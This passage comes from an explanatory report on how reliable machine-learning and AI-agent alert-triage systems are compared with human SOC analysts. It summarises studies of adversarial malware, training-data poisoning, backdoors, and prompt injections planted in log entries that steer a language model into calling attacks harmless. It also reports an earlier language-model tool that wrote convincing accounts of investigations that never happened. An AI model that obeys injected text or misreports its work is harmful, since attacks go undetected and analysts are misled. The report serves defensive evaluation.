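One way to get the guarantee is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common verdict. A nearby input produces a largely overlapping set of noisy copies, so its vote can't be very different. If there are two possible verdicts, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, and the winning verdict has probability *p*, then the guaranteed distance is

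$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where *Φ*<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 97.7% of noisy copies get the same verdict, *r* is about 2*σ*. More noise can therefore buy a larger distance, but it also hides real differences between inputs and makes the classifier less accurate. Other methods prove the property by analysing the network itself. Vassilev and colleagues say that these are expensive and hard to apply to large models.

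The certificate guarantees that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier wrongly passes a login, the certificate proves that it would wrongly pass every sufficiently similar one.

Distance is also a poor measure of what attackers can do. It makes sense for photographs, because a stop sign with slightly altered pixels still looks like a stop sign, but a malware author only needs the altered file to run and do the same damage. Some of the tools that Kozák and Jureček used add content to unused parts of a program or to its end, where it doesn't affect what the program does. An attacker can add so much this way that the new file differs greatly from the original in its bytes but behaves identically. A very small change, meanwhile, can break a program or make a harmless one harmful.

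*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) counts how many features of an Android app have been changed. This is closer to what the classifier measures, but it treats all changes as equally difficult. In the hospital's logs, the login's time and its source address are each one feature. The intruder can move the login from 02:40 to the afternoon just by waiting, but making it come from the contractor's usual address might require breaking into another company. A useful guarantee would cover every input that achieves the attacker's purpose and that the attacker has the resources to produce, but nobody knows how to specify that set for programs or logs in general.

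The mismatch sometimes helps the defender. Many changes that would fool a classifier in theory don't correspond to any working program or possible network connection, and Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which attacks borrowed from image recognition produced such impossible inputs. A model with no certificate may therefore be harder to fool in practice than in theory. The size of the difference depends on the features, and the supplier has to measure it by testing.

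### Attackers who know the defence

Published defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found this for language models.

Sometimes a defence passes its tests because the tests were badly suited to it. Android malware detectors often describe an app by a long list of yes-or-no features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi point out that researchers had tested such detectors with attacks designed for quantities that vary smoothly, such as pixel brightness, and then rounded the results to yes or no, which spoiled many of the attacks. One defence had held up well against 15 attacks but failed against a new one that the pair designed for yes-or-no features. They altered lists of features rather than working apps, so a real attacker might find evasion harder,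 but the earlier tests had still made the defence look much stronger than it was.

Defences against prompt injection have had similar trouble. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes this to existing defences that check each piece of incoming text rather than whether the agent's next step serves the user's task, and to adversarial training that covers too few of the strategies attackers use. Checking each step against the task should catch an agent that starts emailing patient records while investigating a login. It would probably be less useful if the injected text only leads the agent to conclude that the login was innocent, because closing an alert is a normal way to end an investigation.

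Much of the work in 2026 puts the protection outside the model, in ordinary code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a program that checked the model's answers for secrets before delivering them let none through. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that, for its design, injected text can't authorise an action, but only test results on whether such text can influence the model's answer.

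*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more cautiously that the field doesn't yet know whether external controls on an agent's actions will withstand a strong attacker who has optimised against them, and sets out a protocol for testing this. Even if they do, they would meet only part of a SOC's needs. Ordinary code can check whether an answer contains a known password or whether an agent has permission to disable an account, but not whether the 02:40 login really was maintenance, so an agent with permission to close alerts could still close the wrong one.

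### Drift

Drift is change in normal activity or in attacks that makes a trained model less accurate over time. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on last year's logins, then lets its clerical staff work from home. New addresses and late hours become routine, so a login that would have suggested a stolen password last year may now come from someone working in the evening. If this raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, a network with a million events a day would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

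The SOC would notice that, but it is much less likely to notice a change in the attacks. If intruders switch to a tool the classifier has never encountered, recall falls, but nobody receives an alert about the attacks it misses. A month with few real alarms could mean that there were fewer attacks or that the classifier has become worse at finding them.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this gives attackers a chance to poison the data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these systems on data from the running plant because normal readings shift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data, so that the detector learns to accept those signals in the real attack.

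A supplier can avoid this by freezing the model, but then drift makes the model steadily less accurate. Updating it every night limits drift but gives an attacker many more opportunities. Most suppliers will want to update it occasionally, with some screening of the new data. The screening is difficult because it has to separate legitimate changes in behaviour from malicious ones, and the hospital bought the detector because it couldn't reliably do that itself.

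## How often do machine-learning defences fail in tests and in use?

Machine-learning defences make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH to measure this for agents that triage alerts. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a network under attack through ordinary monitoring software, which raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. An agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding logs, and then had to escalate or dismiss it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 belonged to the attack.

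All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they followed five different designs. The simplest made up to three searches and then decided. Another used each result to choose the next search, and another ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. The remaining two reviewed their own conclusions before committing to them. The simplest design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, the lowest share of the five. The design that missed the most, at 70.2%, processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest.

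When the agent reviewed its own decisions, it introduced more errors than it corrected. In one design it corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, and in the other it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made most of its 95 changes without new evidence, by reinterpreting records it had already read.

The agents also tended to treat an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. If the hospital's agent searches for earlier activity from the address behind the 02:40 login and finds none, that is a poor reason to dismiss the alert, since the login looked suspicious partly because the address was new. The design that let each search guide the next dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For the simplest design, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

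These empty searches provided almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding a single record, and 82% of those alerts (937) were harmless. But 82% of the whole sample was harmless, so dismissing the same number of alerts at random would have worked about as well. In 391 of the 602 cases where an agent missed an attack alert, though, it had found some records and still reached the wrong conclusion.

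Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these tendencies. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

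### How hard was the test?

The sample was much easier than the fall from 40.4% to 3.1% suggests. Every alert comes from a detection rule, and the published breakdown shows that two rules, both about web requests that ended in errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity. A simple filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts and beaten AIDA on every measure.

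| System | Attack alerts missed | False alarms among escalated alerts | Share of alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest of the five designs | 91 of 225 (40.4%) | 1 of 135 | 10.8% |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 (3.1%) | 12 of 230 | 18.4% |
| Two-rule filter | 5 of 225 (2.2%) | 0 of 220 | 17.6% |

The false-alarm counts for the two agent systems follow from their published precision and recall. Nobody could use the filter in practice, because choosing its two rules requires knowing the answers, and on most networks harmless mistakes would trigger such rules too. But its score shows that a system could do extremely well on this sample with almost no ability to tell an attack from normal activity.

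AIDA's few misses are also unevenly spread. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the attacker's scans of the web server, but only one of the other five attack alerts. It missed all three alerts from a scan for other services, and one of the two set off when the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine, a much more serious step than scanning. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge, so the test provides very little evidence of how AIDA handles an intruder who is already inside.

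Another reason the poor scores of the original five designs are hard to interpret is that they count alerts rather than attacks. The attacker's search for hidden directories on the web server produced 126 alerts. If an agent had dismissed half of them, an analyst would still have learned of the search from the half it escalated. But an intruder who sets off only one or two alerts could go undetected if the agent made a single mistake.

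It is also unclear whether AIDA's division of labour produced the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The judge helped by removing false alarms. In the main test it overturned 31 verdicts, all of which had wrongly classed harmless activity as an attack. Much of the gain in recall may have come from the investigator's instructions, which included a warning that, for scans and similar events, the alert itself is often the only evidence, and that a lack of supporting records doesn't make it harmless. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

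They also tried AIDA on a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, where it missed one of about 20 attack alerts. With so few attack alerts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The choice of language model affected the results much more than the scenario did. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA did as well with one small open model as with GPT-4.1, but with another it caught only 9.3% of the attack alerts. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore expect the system's error rates to change whenever the supplier replaces the language model.

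Attacks were also far too common in the sample. They made up 18% of alerts, compared with about 0.01% in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. If its error rates stayed the same and only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.969}{0.0001 \times 0.969 + 0.9999 \times 0.0117} \approx 0.8\%$$

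instead of the 95% it achieved in the test. It could still be very useful, because it would reduce 10,000 alerts to about 120 and would usually keep the real one.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) also found that a language model dismissed a large share of attacks, as in ALERT-BENCH. In a simulated network, the model removed 90% of the false positives it received but also 31–44% of the attacks.

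### An agent in live use

Evidence from live use avoids some of these problems. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts in the security operations centre of a large internet company. It processed 53,849 alerts over several months. Staff checked ten of its investigations a day, 980 in all (about 2% of the alerts), and found that more than 96% of those had succeeded.

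An investigation succeeded if the agent correctly identified the attack's entry point, such as the download that first brought a malicious program onto a machine. This is a different task from deciding whether an alert is an attack. In the hospital's case, SherAgent would try to work out how the intruder got in after someone had decided that the 02:40 login needed investigating. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how many real attacks the SOC dismissed by mistake. The main comparison also left out cases that nobody could have solved, for example because the company had deleted the relevant logs.

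If the staff chose the 980 cases at random, chance should move the result by only about one percentage point either way. A bigger concern is that the reviewers were the SOC's own analysts, who work with SherAgent's reports every day. Someone who starts from a plausible account of an attack may not notice that it is wrong. Even if the figure is right, up to about 2,000 of the 53,849 investigations failed.

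The company had good reason to check by hand. Its previous tool, also built on a language model, reported a high success rate, but an audit by Li and colleagues found that only 64.7% of its investigations had succeeded. The tool had been producing convincing reports of things that hadn't happened. SherAgent does this less often. In 25 cases that nobody could have solved, which the researchers picked because the old tool had reported them as solved, SherAgent named a false entry point in two or three. It also gave the same result in all three runs in only 88.5% of cases, so in roughly one case in nine the answer depended partly on chance.

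Li and colleagues also compared SherAgent with three academic research tools on 175 real cases whose answers they had established by hand. SherAgent found the entry point in 92.2% of the cases, while the research tools found it in between 17.7% and 28.5%. The main reason for the difference seems to be missing data. One of the research tools, DepImpact, traces an unbroken chain of recorded events back from the alert. It found the entry point in all 50 cases with complete logs, though the scoring ignored any wrong answers it gave alongside the right one. It found none in the other 125 cases, where some records were missing. The research tools would face fewer incomplete logs in everyday work, because only 11.4% of the company's cases had gaps, but testing them only on complete logs would not have revealed this weakness.

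### Altered malware

Deliberate attacks can push error rates much higher, by amounts that vary from product to product. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used automated tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows files and checked which detectors still recognised them. One detector, EMBER, is a classifier that researchers have used as a standard test for years. In the larger of two collections, it detected 18,750 of the original files but missed 18,441 of those after alteration.

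Commercial antivirus products did far better. Košťál and Jureček ran altered files through VirusTotal, which at the time combined the verdicts of 70 antivirus engines, and looked separately at ten products that a testing laboratory had rated highly. Most, but not all, of the ten resisted the altered files, and some products outside this group were highly vulnerable. The published results don't name the vendors, so a hospital can't use them to check its own product.

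These results may make antivirus look weaker than it is. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the altered files still worked, and an attacker gains nothing by getting a broken program past a detector. The engines on VirusTotal may also lack protections that paying customers have, such as a cloud service that runs a suspicious file and watches what it does. But most of the alterations were designed to fool research classifiers, and those aimed at EMBER transferred poorly to the leading products, so someone who targeted a particular product might do better. One tool's developers claim success rates above 92% against two commercial products, although Košťál and Jureček had to change parts of that tool and didn't try to reproduce the result.

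They also tested poisoning, this time only on research classifiers. When altered malware with false labels made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered files that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A supplier that verifies its labels would be harder to attack this way.

### Instructions hidden in logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often prompt injections planted in log entries succeed. They asked a language model to classify an entry, summarise it and recommend a response, as a SOC might. An injection succeeded if the model called the attack harmless, omitted or downplayed it, or advised doing nothing. With no defences, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. The strongest defence cut this to 11.8% by telling the model that log fields were untrusted and restricting its output to a few fixed answers.

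That average covers four kinds of injected text, two of which hardly ever worked. An attacker who knew this would use the other two, which succeeded on average about 50% of the time with no defence and 24% with the strongest defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. The most effective kind of text corrupted 96% of them with no defence and 38% with the strongest.

The defence with the best average wasn't the best for every task. When the model only had to classify entries, one kind of injection succeeded 68% of the time with no defence. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted cut this to 15%, but adding the restriction on its answers raised it to 33%. A SOC that chose a defence for classification by the overall average would have made that attack more than twice as likely to succeed as with the warning alone.

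All of these figures come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that was already old when the study appeared. The logs were synthetic and the model had no tools, so the results don't show what would happen with a current agent that can search for more evidence or disable an account. A newer model might resist these injections but be vulnerable to others. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published findings. It predicted that the best-known kind of injection would get 92% of attacks past an undefended classifier, but that kind never worked when they tried it on the real model. Their results for GPT-4o mini may be just as unreliable for predicting how the models that SOCs use now would perform.

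### Why laboratory scores mislead

Researchers have long known that results like these are hard to reproduce on real networks. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions despite so much published research. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising what resembles its training examples, whereas intrusion detection often requires finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, mistakes have serious consequences, and there is little realistic public data to test on. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined papers from leading security conferences and found recurring errors, including unrepresentative data, unrealistic proportions of attacks, models that learn an accidental shortcut, no comparison with simpler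 methods, and testing only in the laboratory.

ALERT-BENCH has several of these problems. It draws on a single family of recorded scenarios, and attacks are far more common in its main sample than in a working SOC. A comparison with the two-rule filter would have immediately revealed a shortcut in the sample. AIDA did not necessarily use the shortcut, since it judged each alert separately and had no list of which rules were harmless, but the score can't show that it did anything harder.

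EMBER is an example of how much a detector's score can change with the data. Its developers reported that their original model detected about 93% of the malware in their own test and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. The later version that Košťál and Jureček used, trained on files from 2018, caught only 42.1% of the malware in one of their collections and 73.4% in the other, before they altered any of it. Drift probably explains some of the drop. EMBER2024, a successor trained mostly on files from 2023 and 2024, caught 97.6% of the first collection, perhaps partly because some of the same files were in its training data.

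Laboratory tests can also make a defence look worse than it is in use. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they form part of larger systems. A product that combines a classifier with signatures and a check on what the file does can catch malware that evades the classifier. This may be one reason why alterations that defeated EMBER almost every time had so little effect on the leading antivirus products. The 98% evasion rate applies to EMBER, not to antivirus products in general.

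### Do real attackers use these techniques?

Error rates under attack would matter much less if intruders never attacked the models. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that most attackers use simple tactics. Much of the research on evasion relies on gradients, which are calculated with access to a model's internals and show which features affect its score most. Apruzzese and colleagues say security practitioners have not prioritised defences against gradient-based attacks because real attackers get by without them. Their evidence includes the 100 altered phishing pages mentioned earlier, whose makers were trying to fool a detector but didn't need any mathematics to do it.

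Later work hasn't overturned this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, where an outsider can't see the model's internals or easily test inputs on it, but it offers no new evidence about what attackers do. The research tools are also inconvenient, so a criminal who can buy a stolen password has little reason to use them. Košťál and Jureček had to repair several of them before they would run reliably, and one sometimes returned the same output for many different files.

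The techniques can work on real products. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers fooled a classifier that Google uses in production, and they note that an attacker could do this by trial and error, without gradients. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that attackers don't use these techniques, because successful evasion sets off no alert.

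The argument from simplicity is also much less reassuring about agents. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker only has to send a request that the hospital's server will log, and needs no access to the model or technical knowledge of it. The attacker adds a few words of injected text to an attack they were going to make anyway. This carries some risk for the attacker, because nobody has an innocent reason to write instructions to a security analyst in a username, and a fixed rule that looks for such text could raise an alert before the agent reads it.

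## How reliable are human analysts?

Researchers have tested security software far more often than they have tested the people who work with it, so evidence about human accuracy comes from a handful of small studies. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), one of the best, tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own security operations centre (SOC) some weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes, and they couldn't consult each other or use AI. Two of the cases were real attacks: a machine trying to contact a server that controls malware, and a malicious script.

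The analysts judged the cases correctly 60 times out of 72, or 83%. On the two attacks, they gave the right verdict 19 times out of 24, called the attack harmless four times and left one answer blank. The analysts who answered were unanimous on two of the six cases and split on the other four. Two analysts picked at random would have agreed about 77% of the time on cases both had answered.

Even the correct label for an alert can be debatable. Moosmann and colleagues count a flood of Windows connection checks from one machine as a false positive, although they note that the machine should never have produced them.

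### People and models on the same files

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) asked 38 experts from security companies and universities and 72 students to classify 20 Windows programs, of which 11 were malicious and nine harmless. Participants worked from reports of what each file contained and what it did when run in isolation. Each report started empty, and participants spent points to open each type of information. The experts averaged 16.1 correct answers and the students 13.7. Nobody got all 20 right, and experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer.

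Two models trained on 21,944 other files scored 17 and 16 out of 20, about as well as an average expert, but the conditions differed. The models were given almost the whole report, while the people could also look at antivirus verdicts and search the internet. Aonzo and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure who performs better, and 20 files would be too few to tell.

The study is more informative about how people and models work. The experts opened about four types of information per file. The researchers retrained the models on the types that experts used most, and gave them only what the five best experts had opened. The models then classified no more than half of the files correctly, whereas the experts had got all of them right.

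| Source | Who made the judgements | Attacks recognised | Harmless cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 SOC analysts, six real cases | 79% | 85% |
| Aonzo and colleagues | 38 malware experts, 20 programs | about 85% | about 74% |

These percentages count blank answers as errors. They don't measure what share of real attacks a hospital's analysts dismiss by mistake on an ordinary shift, and no good measurement of that exists. SOC records can't provide one because hardly anyone rechecks closed alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, reports that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but the only source it gives for these figures is "SOC operational data". Its agent caught 97.1% of attacks, which is above the human range, but the analysts didn't take the same test.

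Planting attacks is one way to measure how often analysts miss them. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) replayed ten attacks through a working SOC's sensors and mixed the resulting alerts with genuine harmless ones. Two junior analysts independently investigated each of the 200 alerts. The study was designed to examine how analysts investigate rather than how often they are right, but a SOC could use the same method to estimate its miss rate.

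### When attacks are rare

Attacks made up a third of the cases in one of these tests and more than half in the other. These high rates probably make analysts look more accurate than they are, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this by having each participant handle 300 emails in simulated office work. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so halving the rate from 20% to 10% would reduce accuracy about as much as halving it from 2% to 1%.

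The study tested 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky, and those in the group where attacks were rarest saw only three each. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, although Kaspersky adds that psychologists generally regard the effect itself as proven. Nobody knows how far the trend continues as attacks become rarer, towards the one alert in 10,000 that Ndichu and colleagues cite for a large SOC.

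Sawyer and Hancock conclude that the more attacks software stops, the worse people become at catching the rest. Suppose staff spot 80% of 100 malicious emails, so 20 succeed. A filter then blocks 90 of the 100, and the staff, who now rarely see one, spot only 60% of the remaining ten, so four succeed. That is far fewer than 20, but only two would have succeeded if the staff had still spotted 80%.

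A security operations centre might get better work from its analysts by using software to remove false alarms from their queues, because real attacks would then make up a larger share of the alerts they read. This depends on the software not discarding real attacks as well.

### Too many alerts

Most tests also give people time to read every case, which SOC analysts often don't have. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. At five minutes each, the pace of Moosmann and colleagues' test, 3,000 alerts would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, and a typical SOC has only two to ten staff.

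Unread alerts can matter more than misjudged ones. If analysts read a share *c* of the alerts that come from attacks and recognise a share *r* of those they read, the SOC's recall is

$$c \times r$$

With *c* at 50% and *r* at 80%, the SOC catches 40% of the attack alerts. It can catch more by choosing well which alerts to read, but it then depends on the method used to choose them, usually a severity score from the detection software.

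For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 about their work. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produce very large numbers of false alarms, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation. The hospital's own vulnerability scanner, for instance, probes every machine on the network. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such an alarm, because only someone who knows about the scanner can tell that the probing is harmless.

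Checking these alarms is tedious, and the interviews suggest that it can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them to alarms in general. Ndichu and colleagues list some ways analysts cope: writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the software's scores. An intruder who knows these habits can try to trigger only the kinds of alerts that analysts don't open.

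It is much less clear how much accuracy analysts lose over a shift. Ndichu and colleagues define the loss as the difference between an analyst's accuracy at the start and after *t* hours, but the evidence they cite for it is analysts' impressions and practitioners' reports. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes a trial in which analysts working by hand wrote shorter reports as they went on and left out key observations. That fits fatigue, though a shorter report can still reach the right verdict. Moosmann and colleagues also mention a 2019 study in which Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives had no significant effect on how SOCs worked.

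### The Target breach

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, an American retailer, even though its security software had raised alarms. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the breach in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), largely from press reports and outside experts' analyses.

The intruders got into Target's network on 12 November with credentials stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor. They tested their malware on a few tills and had installed it on most of Target's tills by 30 November. That day they also installed software to send the card data out of the network, and Target's FireEye detection system raised an alarm. It raised more on 2 December, when the intruders installed updated versions of that software and began moving the data out. Target's antivirus software had flagged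 the same server around 28 November. The security team didn't act on the warnings and hadn't allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Target confirmed the breach on 15 December, three days after the US Department of Justice contacted the company.

*CORTEX* (2025), which presents a system of AI agents for triaging alerts, treats the Target breach as an example of a team overwhelmed by unimportant alerts. That may be right, but Target gave a somewhat different account in March 2014, saying that its team had evaluated the activity that reached it and decided that no immediate follow-up was needed. By that account, the team misjudged an alert it had read, and having fewer alerts might not have prevented the mistake.

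The team also had time to act. About two days passed between the first FireEye alarm and the start of the theft, and the data then flowed out for nearly two weeks. Automatic deletion might have stopped the intruders, but they might have found another way to get the data out. The breach is one case, and it became famous because the team didn't act on the alarms, so we can't infer from it how often analysts make this mistake.

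### Tricks, bribes and tired eyes

Social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker, is the human counterpart of evasion. An intruder might phone the SOC, pose as the contractor and explain the 02:40 login, much as another might wait until 14:00 to log in and so lower a classifier's score. Both supply the signs of innocence that the defender relies on.

An intruder can rehearse against a copy of a classifier thousands of times without anyone noticing, whereas each attempt to fool an analyst may alert her. If a caller claims to be a contractor, she can hang up and ring the contractor on a number she already has. A classifier can use only the information in its inputs. An AI agent with the right tools can look for more, but anything it reads may contain a prompt injection.

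A bribed analyst or an infiltrator resembles a backdoored model, because each appears normal until the attack. KnowBe4, which sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company caught him because he started loading malware as soon as his work computer arrived, and a more patient infiltrator might have gone undetected for much longer.

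For criminals, a corrupt analyst is a less dependable tool than a backdoor in the classifier, which works at any hour. In a SOC where ten analysts share the work equally, an alert has only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the corrupt analyst unless the criminals can arrange the timing. They also risk being reported when they try to recruit someone. But a corrupt analyst can adapt by deleting records or warning the intruder, while a backdoor does only what its makers prepared.

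Fatigue is a weaker match for drift. Both reduce accuracy without any single obvious failure, but a tired analyst recovers with sleep, while a model stays outdated until someone retrains it. Habit is a closer human equivalent because rest doesn't correct it. The junior analysts whom Kersten and colleagues watched often relied on what they remembered about an alert. One said that a particular alert usually came from misconfigured telephone traffic. Only one of the five checked the records to see how often an alert had occurred before. An analyst's memory of an alert can be accurate at first and wrong a few months later.

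### Do people fail separately?

Analysts also differ from each other in ways that copies of a model don't. The five analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study came from the same university programme and had the same training and about three months' experience, yet they gathered evidence in very different orders. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, three analysts misjudged one of the two attacks and a fourth misjudged the other.

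The value of such differences depends on how far mistakes coincide. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share *q* of attacks, and that their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Two checkers that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated. A second copy of the same classifier adds nothing, because it misses the same 20%.

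Most alerts get only one reader, so the difference between human and machine errors matters mainly across organisations. Suppose criminals use one trick against 100 hospitals, and the analyst at each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the analysts' mistakes are unrelated, the trick succeeds at about 20 hospitals. If all 100 hospitals run the same classifier, it succeeds at all of them or at none. If the classifier also misses 20% of tricks, a trick chosen at random would still succeed at 20 hospitals on average, but criminals who have a copy of the classifier can test tricks on it until one works, and then use that trick everywhere.

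Different analysts can make the same mistakes, though. In the malware game, most of the experts got the same three files wrong, even though the experts came from different companies. One file was a virus that infects other files. The other two were harmless: a component of a popular video game, and a shortcut program written by the researchers that intercepts keystrokes much as a password stealer does. Students did much better than the experts on two of the three. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that the experts were consistently misled while the students answered more randomly. A trick that exploits what experts have learned to look for can therefore fool most of them.

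Models can differ more than the argument assumes. The five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested all used GPT-4.1, yet only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five. If their misses had been unrelated, the number would have been between about 4 and 22, so the designs shared some blind spots but not most. A SOC can get some variety by running several designs, at extra cost, but customers who all run the same product in the same way don't get that benefit.

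Attackers can also tailor a trick to each person, which used to take hours of research. Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training, describes research presented in 2026 in which an automated system wrote personalised phishing messages to 7,700 people, starting from only their email addresses. Personalisation nearly tripled the share who clicked. The recipients weren't analysts examining alerts, but the result suggests that differences between people will protect organisations less as tailoring gets easier.

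### What error rates leave out

An analyst who has worked at the hospital for years may know that the contractor's usual engineer retired last month, or that the radiology department tests its backup on the first Monday. In Kersten and colleagues' study, analysts drew on their memory of related alerts in 22% of investigations. Software can use some local knowledge too. All 12 analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study recognised a scheduled security scan, but an agent with access to the company's asset database could have looked up the machine that ran it. Analysts' advantage is knowing things that nobody has written down, and it shrinks as organisations keep better records.

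Human analysts also don't always know where to look. In the same test, they complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. Kersten, Zambon and colleagues (2023) showed that following a set procedure raised junior analysts' odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. An analyst who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 86% of the time with the procedure.

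People can also recognise that something is odd without having seen an example of it. One malicious program in the game contacted an internet address that began with "phone2347", which looks suspicious to a person because nothing else about the program had to do with phones. The models scored such names only by how random the letters were, and these weren't random enough. A language model might well notice the mismatch, so this example is stronger evidence against the classifiers of 2023 than against current agents.

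Analysts can be held accountable for their decisions, but software can't. A manager can ask an analyst why she closed an alert, though the reasons she gives aren't always the real ones, and can retrain her, or dismiss her if she took a bribe. Having to answer for her decisions may make her more careful. But holding her responsible after a breach doesn't recover the stolen records, and a security operations centre that uses a classifier can still hold somebody responsible for choosing it and setting its limits.

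### Minutes and days

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike, in its *2026 Global Threat Report*, put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells products to stop them. Even so, defenders now can expect to have less time than the two days Target had.

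*CORTEX* cites a 2025 IBM report in which organisations took 241 days on average to identify and contain a breach. That is about 12,000 times as long as an intruder's breakout, but the ratio doesn't measure how much slower analysts are, because the two figures cover different work. Much of the 241 days passes before anyone notices the breach, and containing it means finding everything the intruder touched, whereas breakout is only one early step in an intrusion.

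Analysts decide quickly once they start on a case. The malware experts took about a minute and a half per file, and Moosmann and colleagues' analysts had five minutes per case. Tsegai and colleagues' agent system, AIDA, took about 13 seconds per alert. Saving a few minutes would rarely matter against a 29-minute breakout. The time an alert spends waiting for an analyst to read it can matter much more, especially at 02:40, when the hospital may have one analyst on duty or none.

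A well-staffed team can be fast enough to stop an average breakout. KnowBe4's SOC noticed suspicious activity on the infiltrator's computer at 21:55 and had isolated the machine by about 22:20. That response took about 25 minutes, four minutes less than the average breakout, but no human team could have stopped the 27-second one.

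## Why is conventional security software trusted, and does it deserve it?

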